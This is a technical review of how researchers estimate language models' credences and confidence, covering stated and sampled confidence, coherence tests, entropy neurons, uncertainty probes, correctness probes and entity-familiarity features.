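One way to estimate a model's credence is to ask how confident it is. But the program draws the reply at random, so the model might write "95%" in one run and "80%" in the next, and at most one of these can be its credence. Researchers can repeat the question and see where the replies cluster.

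The second method treats consistency across samples as confidence. If a model names the same film director in 95 of 100 runs, then on this method its credence in that answer is about 95%. However, the share depends on the sampling settings, including the temperature, discussed above, and top-p. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p, so a low p makes almost any model look consistent. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off would avoid the distortion, but they still object that nobody has explained why the shares should track credences. Nakkiran and colleagues have since partly explained why a base model's shares match its accuracy, but matching accuracy is different from tracking credences.

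The third method uses output probabilities directly, which requires a rule for getting from tokens to a proposition. Suppose someone asks a model whether a volcano erupted in 1990, and the next-token probabilities are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Sure", 0.20 for "No", 0.15 for "Probably" and 0.05 for irrelevant tokens. Keeling and Street consider three rules:

| Rule | Credence in an eruption | Objection |
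|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Ignores other ways of agreeing |
| Add up all the ways of agreeing | 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 | Irrelevant tokens lower the result |
| Divide agreement by agreement plus denial | 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 | Ignores "Probably" |

"Probably" itself expresses a degree of confidence, so there is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of saying "Probably" with a 50% chance of saying "Yes". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities, so a rule based on one wording would be arbitrary. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 than from the base version.

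Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the last rule. They define a model's credence in p as

cr(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p))

where assent(p) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing in reply to "Is it the case that p?", and dissent(p) is the total for all the ways of denying it. They leave out hedged replies on purpose. A speaker should say "I am certain" only if the underlying credence is high, and researchers can test whether a model meets this standard only if its hedges don't help to define its credence. They acknowledge that the definition wouldn't work for a model that can lie, because it takes the model's answers at face value.

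Wagner and Abend's coin example raises a further difficulty. A model that aims for accuracy would almost always agree that the coin will land heads. The formula would then give the model a credence near 1 in heads, even if the model reports the probability of heads as 0.6.

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that pretrained models generally have no beliefs, because a false belief is defective, whereas a pretrained model's internal states work as they should if they help to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Training a model to be truthful could make truth the standard for its states, and so make them beliefs. If they are right, the case for credences is weakest for the models whose output probabilities are best calibrated. The models for which the case is stronger have often had the kind of training that concentrates their answers.

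### Testing whether the numbers are coherent

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with truth as its aim ought to have coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the laws of probability. Their argument, which comes from the philosopher James Joyce, is that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. For example, with credences of 0.7 in an eruption and 0.5 in no eruption, the squared errors add up to 0.34 if the volcano erupts and 0.74 if it doesn't. Coherent credences of 0.6 and 0.4 give smaller totals in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72.

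Matta and colleagues turned this requirement into tests of measured confidences. One test checks whether confidences in rival answers add up to 1. As described above, the confidences that the model reported about its own answers failed this test badly. Shares of sampled answers pass automatically because they always add up to 1.

Another test used questions with two steps, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?" Matta and colleagues compared a model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, with the director's name supplied in the prompt. They reason that the second step alone is easier, so confidence on it should be at least as high. When they measured confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers, it was lower on the second step for 31% of the questions. When they used the model's stated confidence, this happened only about 5%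 of the time, but mainly because stated confidence was close to 1 for nearly every question.

The 31% figure is weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems, because a coherent model can fail this test. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that the director is Smith, and it knows who Smith's spouse is. The director is really Jones, whose spouse the model doesn't know. The model's confidence on the full question is about 0.9, and it should fall after the prompt names Jones.

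The sampling method could also produce failures. Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. This can reverse the order of two confidences. If each answer is a single token, an answer with probability 0.5 and fifty rivals at 0.01 each rises to 0.98, while an answer with probability 0.55 and one rival at 0.45 rises only to 0.60. With only 16 samples, chance alone can easily move an answer's share of them by 0.1. Matta and colleagues recognise that a failure could come from the model's credences or from a mismatch between those credences and its samples. They argue that either would rule out treating the numbers as coherent probabilities.

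A simpler test is to reword the question, which should not change the confidence. Across 1,500 facts, the sampled shares differed by an average of 0.16 between two wordings. Temperature and small samples could also explain part of this gap.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee the other properties. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that had received further reinforcement learning from human feedback, using 200 questions per test. The calibration error of the sampled shares fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.33, but their AUROC, which measures how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.59 to 0.50, which is chance level.

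## What do entropy neurons and probes of token uncertainty measure?

Output probabilities depend partly on how sharply a model concentrates its next-token distribution. Many models have a few neurons in the last layer that adjust this concentration. Researchers have also trained linear probes on one model's activations to predict whether a larger model will be certain of the next token. Both are often described as being about a model's "confidence" or "uncertainty", so readers may confuse what they measure with how likely the model takes an event to be.

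### How an entropy neuron works

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how certain last-layer neurons can change the entropy of the output while barely changing which token ranks first. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. The MLP multiplies the neuron's activation, a single number, by a fixed vector of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream.

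Two operations lie between the last layer and the logits. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the residual vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, and the unembedding matrix W turns the result into one logit per token. Leaving out some learned scales and offsets,

logits = W (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

where x is the final residual vector. In GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, x has 768 entries and there are 50,257 logits. The matrix responds much more strongly to some directions of x than to others. Stolfo and colleagues measured this with a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into 768 perpendicular input directions and gives the strength of the response to each. The strengths drop almost to zero at around the 755th direction. A vector along one of the last dozen or so directions therefore has almost no effect on any logit, although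 it still adds to the length of x. Entropy neurons add vectors that lie almost entirely along these directions. The rest follows in four steps:

1. The neuron's activation rises, and a long vector enters the residual stream along directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores.
2. The residual vector grows longer, so its standard deviation rises.
3. LayerNorm divides every entry by this larger number, including the entries that determine the logits.
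4. All the logits shrink in about the same proportion, and the softmax produces a flatter distribution.

If two tokens have logits 2 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If an entropy neuron then adds a vector at right angles to the residual vector and 1.73 times as long, the residual vector doubles in length, by Pythagoras, so the logits halve to 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, but the same token ranks first. Doubling the temperature would have the same effect, but a user sets one temperature for a whole text, while an entropy neuron's activation can change at every token.

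### Finding the neurons and testing the mechanism

Stolfo and colleagues credit Katz and Belinkov with first noticing entropy neurons. They credit Gurnee and colleagues with naming them, after finding that raising their activations changed the output entropy more than raising those of other neurons. The neurons stand out because their output weights are large, yet they change all the logits by nearly the same amount, and adding a constant to every logit has no effect on the softmax. Training usually penalises large weights, so weights that stay large with no obvious effect on the output probably affect it less directly.

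To test whether they act through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, in either direction, over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this in two ways. The total effect lets LayerNorm's divisor change with the residual vector, whereas the direct effect holds the divisor at its original value. The share of a neuron's effect that passes through LayerNorm is then

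1 − direct effect / total effect

If replacing a neuron's activation changes the loss by 0.010 in total but by only 0.002 with the divisor held fixed, 80% of the effect passes through the divisor. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total effect did not differ significantly from the direct effect, which is measured with the divisor fixed. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was substantially smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

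Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, LLaMA2 7B, Gemma 2B and two sizes of Pythia. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Training methods may explain part of the difference. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model, one of them trained with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. The directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores were more pronounced in the version trained with dropout.

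Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism more drastically by replacing LayerNorm's changing divisor with a fixed number throughout GPT-2. They did this one part at a time, training the model a little after each replacement. With a fixed divisor, a neuron can no longer rescale the logits by lengthening the residual vector, and the entropy neurons became inactive. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, still predicted most text almost as well as before, and its loss on a filtered test set rose only from 2.37 to 2.40. On the unfiltered set, its average loss rose from 2.44 to 130 because of a very small number of texts. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model was extremely overconfident on these texts, which contained tokens missing from the extra training data.

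### What makes entropy neurons active

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average and compared the loss on each token with and without this limit. They found that the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's top prediction is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong, which they call hedging. In the two-token example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.45 bits if the favoured token comes next, and lowers it from 3.07 to 1.89 bits if the other one does. Hedging lowers the average loss if the model would otherwise be overconfident.

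In the clearest case, Stolfo and colleagues showed the model 100-token passages, each repeated twice in a row. During the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking back at the first, so its loss and entropy fall. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Holding neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy reduced entropy during the second by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more certain. In ordinary web text with a repeated six-token phrase, the reduction was at most about 20%.

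The signal comes partly from induction heads, which are attention modules that attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote that following token. When Stolfo and colleagues made the strongest induction head attend only to the start of the text, neuron 2378's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, which carries no information about which token to copy, the activation stayed at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to depend mostly on whether the model is copying, regardless of the text's content.

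### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second type of neuron, which moves the next-token distribution towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. These frequencies are a sensible fallback when a model can't predict the next token well from the context. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the next-token distribution was closer to these frequencies when its entropy was high.

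A token frequency neuron changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. To identify such neurons, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average, then undid any resulting change in the logits along the direction that corresponds to log frequency. If this removed much of the neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron had been acting along that direction. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons act on the logits directly and don't depend on LayerNorm.

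One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, brings the output closer to the token frequencies and raises its entropy by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so lowering their probability moves the output towards the true frequencies. In Pythia 1B, these neurons changed the distance between the output and the token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

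Token frequency neurons can also change the ranking of tokens, because they treat common and rare tokens differently. Suppose "No" is more common than "Yes" in the training text. A neuron that promotes common tokens would then raise the probability of "No" relative to "Yes", whatever the question.

### Entropy neurons in newer models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that entropy neurons don't account for the difference in confidence between pretrained models and models trained as assistants, which are overconfident. They compared pretrained and further-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that each pair had largely the same entropy neurons.

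*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) examined what entropy neurons do when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy, then repeats the start of that sentence for the model to complete. The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or give some other answer. Tighidet and colleagues set the entropy neurons to their average activations and counted how often the answer changed category. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons.

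| Model | Answers that changed category | Other answers that became copies | The same, with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

The second and third percentage columns count only prompts for which the model originally gave neither the copied nor the remembered answer. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effect is larger than chance in most models, but at most 1% of all answers changed category. Few of the changes were from remembered to copied answers, except in Mistral-7B, where 2.2% of remembered answers became copies.

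The numbers are so small because the models always gave their most likely token, and shrinking all the logits in proportion can't change which token that is. The few answers that did change must have changed because the neurons also affect some logits more than others. Stronger interventions make these side effects larger. When Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons in Llama-3-8B about three standard deviations above their average, 99.5% of the answers changed category. The entropy neurons in that model also lack the unusually large output weights of those in GPT-2, so a search based on weight size could miss them.

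*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) examined the link between entropy neurons and induction heads in a more practical setting, where models answer questions or write summaries from documents in the prompt. The activity of induction heads during a response distinguished responses that the documents supported from those that they didn't, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.73 in four tests. Disabling the five strongest induction heads made correct answers less probable and raised the entropy, but it also reduced the activity of entropy neurons in all three models tested. Disabling 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy, whereas disabling 50 random neurons in the same layer made almost no difference.

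Copying from a document thus makes the next token easier to predict, which lowers the entropy, but it also activates neurons that raise the entropy again. A well-supported answer can therefore look uncertain. In one comparison using Qwen3-8B, Kuleshova and colleagues looked at answers that were marked as unsupported because of high entropy, although the induction heads were active. Only 8.1% of these answers were in fact unsupported.

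To correct this, they multiply the entropy by a number that is small when the induction heads are active. For Llama-2-13B on a set of web questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers from 0.62 to 0.73. The gains were much smaller on a set of conversational questions with short answers, where the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.75 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 4B, and stayed at 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. Kuleshova and colleagues point out that the score measures agreement with the documents, not truth. If a bulletin wrongly puts the chance of an eruption at 5% and the model copies that number, the score will be low, as it should be, because the answer matches the bulletin.

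Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence, and they use entropy and the distance from token frequencies as rough substitutes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* treats their findings as evidence about output calibration, which it distinguishes from how a model forms confidence in an answer while producing it.

### Predicting whether a larger model would be certain

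A model's next-token entropy is a function of its final activations, so we should expect earlier activations to carry some information about it. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, next-token entropy tends to be higher when the sequence of middle-layer activations bends more sharply from one token to the next. A probe is more informative if it recovers something that the output doesn't already show.

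Ahdritz and colleagues looked for information about the source of a model's uncertainty. They reasoned that if a small model is uncertain about the next token and a much larger one is not, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are uncertain, the text itself probably allows many continuations. They ran pairs of models over Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, and labelled the tokens as follows:

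- They kept a token only if the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits.
- If the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic.
- If the large model's entropy was within 0.1 bits of the small model's, they labelled it aleatoric.
- They discarded the tokens in between.

For instance, a small model might have an entropy of 2.5 bits after both "The treaty was signed in" and "The treaty was". If the large model's entropy is 0.1 bits in the first case and 2.45 bits in the second, the next token is labeled epistemic in the first case and aleatoric in the second. A linear probe was then trained to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

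The narrow entropy band is an important control because the entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated. Without it, a probe could do well by recovering only the small model's own entropy, which anyone can compute from the output. Within the band, that entropy was nearly useless as a predictor, with the best possible cut-off giving an AUROC of 0.54 for the two LLaMA pairs below. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the classes so that each preceding token appeared equally often in both. Otherwise the probe could have relied on the preceding token, for example by learning that almost anything can follow a full stop.

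The probes had no training on the other three kinds of text in this table, which gives their AUROC:

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Leaving out the intermediate tokens makes the task easier than it would be in practice. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them and divided the classes at 1 bit, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B on Wikipedia fell to 0.83, still far above the 0.58 from the small model's entropy.

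The probes evidently recovered more than the small model's entropy, but it is less clear what else they recovered. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that models internally represent different types of uncertainty. A simpler possibility is that the probes detect wording that usually leads to a name, a date or some other single right answer. The probes also did well on unfamiliar kinds of text, which is evidence against cues specific to Wikipedia but not against cues common to many kinds of text. In Pythia 1.4B, a probe trained on first-layer activations was already useful, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that probes at that depth may rely on shallow features of the text.

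They also tried a method without probes or labels. They showed the small model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate tokens, then repeated the prompt. They reasoned that a model that lacks knowledge should treat the added token as information and copy it, but should be less inclined to copy when many continuations are natural. They repeated this for several candidates and used the lowest resulting entropy as the score. On tokens in the 2-to-3-bit band, the score gave an AUROC of 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 30B, against 0.56 for the small model's original entropy. It failed for Pythia, where the AUROC was no higher than 0.54.

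### Variety in text and chance in the world

The "aleatoric" label in this work covers more than chance. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the high-entropy class as a catch-all, because it also includes tokens about which both models lack knowledge. And as their Vänern prompts showed, a text can have many natural continuations without any random event. An uncertain next token and an uncertain event can therefore occur separately or together:

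| Text so far | Next token | Event |
|---|---|---|
| "Vänern is the largest lake in" | Nearly settled | None |
| "Vänern is" | Wide open | None |
| "The fair die landed on" | Wide open | Each number had a chance of 1/6 |
| "The chance that a fair die lands on six is one in" | Nearly settled | A six has a chance of 1/6 |

If both models were similarly uncertain after the second and third texts, those tokens would get the same label, although only one of them concerns a random event. If a weak small model were uncertain after the last text while the large model predicted "six" with near certainty, the label would be epistemic. That would be correct for the token, because more knowledge would remove the uncertainty about it, but the outcome of the die roll would still be just as uncertain.

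Like answer confidence, token entropy doesn't show which side of 0.5 a credence is on, even when a model answers a question about an event. If the probability of "Yes" equalled the credence in an eruption, credences of 0.1 and 0.9 would both give an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a probe that recovered this entropy perfectly could not distinguish a likely eruption from an unlikely one.

Entropy neurons also make it harder to read event probabilities from the output. If "No" has a probability of 0.88, the implied chance of an eruption is 12%. If an entropy neuron then halves the logits, the implied chance rises to 27%. Repeated wording in the prompt could activate the neuron even if the repetition added no evidence about the volcano.

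An experiment could connect any of these signals to event credence only by varying how likely an event is while holding next-token uncertainty fixed. None of these studies did so. Stolfo and colleagues used web text and repeated passages, Tighidet and colleagues used false statements about settled facts, and Kuleshova and colleagues used documents that either supported an answer or didn't. Ahdritz and colleagues held the small model's token uncertainty nearly fixed, but they varied the larger model's certainty rather than the likelihood of an event.

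A small artificial task in the same paper comes closest. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a model on questions whose answers were 0 or 1. For some questions, they chose the answer at random once and then kept it. For the others, they drew a new random answer each time the question appeared, so the uncertainty came from chance. In the examples they show, the model gave both answers about the same probability for either type of question. When they added an answer to the prompt, the model adopted it for the first type and ignored it for the second. The model had learned to treat missing knowledge and chance differently, even when its output probabilities were alike. But every random answer had the same chance of being 1, so the task could not test whether the model's activations also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

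## What does a probe trained on right and wrong answers recover?

Researchers who want to measure answer confidence usually train a correctness probe, whose label is whether the model's answer was right. That label depends on the question, the truth and the model's answer. Suppose two models are asked whether a volcano will erupt, one answers "Yes" and the other "No", and the volcano doesn't erupt. The label is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, although the event is the same. Some researchers have trained correctness probes on forecasts, but most use questions that involve no uncertain event, such as what year Charles Darwin was born.

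### Predicting success before the model answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model itself would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best prediction for that question was 2/3. They fine-tuned the whole model along with an added output for P(IK), whereas a linear probe is trained on frozen activations.

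P(IK) depended on the prompt as well as the question. A model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state had founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, P(IK) rose to 78%. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) also ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it did much worse on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems (0.62).

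A high rate of right answers doesn't always come from knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that named numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a much simpler method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then let the model answer at temperature 0 and marked the answer right or wrong. Their probe is the difference between two averages:

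w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ(right) is the average activation vector for the questions the model went on to answer correctly, μ(wrong) is the average for the others, and μ is the midpoint between them. If the vectors had only two entries, with μ(right) = (3, 1) and μ(wrong) = (1, 1), then w would be (2, 0) and μ would be (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The researchers judged the score by AUROC because it is a position along a line, not a probability.

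They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on five other sets of questions. For comparison, they asked each model to state, as a percentage, its confidence that it could answer. They also trained classifiers on the text of the questions alone, using embeddings (numerical summaries) from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text alone |
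|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The probe transferred well from trivia to cities, birth years and plain arithmetic, and it usually beat stated confidence. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was an exception on arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and the probe 0.84. A direction computed from 160 trivia questions worked reasonably well, and one computed from 2,560 worked as well as one computed from the full training set.

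On GSM8K, none of the three methods worked well. The models solved only 11–44% of these problems, and the sample solutions in the prompt showed final answers without working. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K itself, it classified 65–67% of cases correctly, against about 50% for the probe trained on trivia. The activations therefore contained some information about success on word problems, but in a different direction from the one learned from trivia. Directions trained on the smaller datasets were also mostly at right angles to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect some of these directions reflect cues specific to one dataset.

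Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt called for an answer. These questions had the lowest scores, lower than those the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also represents confidence. But they had labelled "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, so the low scores may partly reflect the labels.

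### Knowledge, difficulty or familiarity

A high score from the probe could mean that the model has recalled the answer, that the question is easy for any model, or that the topic is familiar to the model, whether or not it knows the particular fact. Each of these would make a right answer more likely, so we can't tell which one the probe detects just from how well it predicts right answers.

The text classifiers' results partly support the difficulty reading. On TriviaQA, a more flexible classifier built from decision trees had an AUROC of 0.83–0.90 and beat the probe for all six models, without access to their activations. Much of what predicts a right answer is therefore in the wording of the question. On most of the other factual questions, the text classifiers did worse than the probe, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that the text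 doesn't. However, a text embedding may leave out information that any good language model would extract from the same question.

There are also signs that the probe picks up familiarity with the person in the question. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The question about A. A. Milne also scored highly, though the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. That score may reflect familiarity with Milne rather than with his birth year. Chi and colleagues (2025) found that when a model retrieves a wrong fact from memory, its internal states look the same as when it retrieves a right one.

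A stricter control is to predict one model's success from another model's activations. If that works equally well, the probe doesn't need information specific to the model that answers. Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, pretrained on different data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, both models should have had higher averages on the same group of questions. Instead, each model's average was higher on the questions it answered correctly, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points.

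In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own success. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the models saw only the question, each predicted the other's success about as well as its own. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted success better than Llama did, even for Llama's own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since a model that knows the right answer can judge any model's answer.

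Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest why such comparisons can miss a real difference. They probed Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. Pairs of models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that perfectly detected when Gemma was right would therefore predict Llama's success about 80% of the time, without any information about Llama. On the full test sets, probes on another model's activations generally predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own activations.

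Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model in a pair had answered correctly and the other had not. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had a consistent advantage of about 5%, which appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones. They think this is because the model retrieves facts from memory. On mathematics questions, there was no advantage at any layer.

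The 5% may overstate what a model's own activations add. If a probe of Gemma's activations had picked up signs of whether Gemma answers correctly, those signs would push its predictions in the wrong direction on exactly the questions where the two models differ. But Gemma's activations would then carry information about its own correctness, so some model-specific signal seems to exist either way.

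Answer confidence is the probability a model itself assigns to its answer being correct, so a probe of Gemma's activations that predicts Llama's mistakes can't be recovering Llama's confidence. Most of what correctness probes recover before a model answers seems to be information that other models' activations also contain, though on factual questions a smaller part seems to be specific to the model.

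A probe applied after the model has answered can also use the answer itself. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* describes a way to separate information in the answer from knowledge of the question. The researchers read the activations at the first token after the answer and tested whether the probe's score adds information beyond the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. They also built a baseline from the words and lengths of the question and answer to rule out shallow cues.

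### Errors in the prompt and errors in the answer

A small change in the label can change what a probe recovers. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect whether an earlier step in the prompt was wrong, not whether the model's own answer was. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In some versions, they changed the result of a step that the model appeared to have already completed, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, to make it wrong.

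The probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested. The best measure based on the models' output probabilities reached only 0.57–0.69 across the models. The probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91, so they had not merely memorised the kinds they were trained on.

Goel and colleagues found that the same probes could not predict which planted errors would make a model fail a problem that it solved without the error. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level. This evidence is more limited because four of the models solved only 23–31% of the original problems and the fifth solved 13%, so there were few cases in which an error could cause a failure.

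When Goel and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, nearly all the replies were at the top or bottom of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at both ends. The probes thus recovered something that stated confidence missed. But this signal is not answer confidence, because a model can detect a wrong step and still answer correctly, or detect no problem and fail on arithmetic that is too hard for it.

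The information a probe recovers also may not affect the answer. In one experiment, the model redid the previous step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The share of problems with planted errors that raised alarms fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

### Signed and unsigned labels

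A correctness probe is trained on an unsigned label, which is 1 when the model's answer is right, whether that answer is "Yes" or "No". The label for an event-probability probe is signed because it is 1 only if the event happens. The same distinction applies to two-choice questions, with "option A is right" in place of the event.

| Right option | Model's answer | Unsigned label: the answer is right | Signed label: A is right |
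|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 |

Suppose option A is right for half of the questions and the model is equally accurate on both halves. Then whether the model answers correctly is independent of which option is right, so a perfect correctness probe would do no better than chance at predicting the right option.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, an experiment published on an internet forum, used the signed label. Gemma 3 27B reasoned in writing about 500 two-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and A was the right answer to exactly half of them. Linear probes then predicted whether A was right from the activations at a single token. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own accuracy, about 86%, only in the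 last 10.

Even a signed label doesn't guarantee that the probe recovers a credence. The model chose the right option 86% of the time, so a probe that detected only which option the model was about to name would also be right 86% of the time. The late rise in accuracy and a result from a second prompt both fit this explanation. Under the second prompt, the model had to pick an option, state its confidence and convert this into a probability for A. The probes succeeded earlier with this prompt, probably because the model had already chosen an option in its written reasoning.

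In *No Answer Needed*, a probe could predict whether a model would succeed before the model had written anything, whereas probes in the forum experiment could not identify the right option until the reasoning was nearly over. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and questions were different and 500 questions are few for fitting a probe to vectors with about 5,000 entries. Still, the two results are compatible, since someone can recognise a question as easy before working out the answer, as a student can with some kinds of sum.

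### Features for known and unknown names

To test whether a model uses a direction in its activations, researchers often add a multiple of that direction to the residual stream and measure how the model's behaviour changes. This is called steering.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used steering to study how models treat familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and not on the other. Each feature's score was the difference between how often it was active on the two groups, so a feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scored 0.85. To find general features, they ranked them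 by their lowest score across the four types of entity. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These features affected what the models did. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse to answer almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The "unknown" feature works at least partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about the entity.

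The researchers also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity. Strengthening the "unknown" feature moved the reply towards "No" and strengthening the "known" feature moved it towards "Yes", though only slightly. Without steering, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for names it didn't know.

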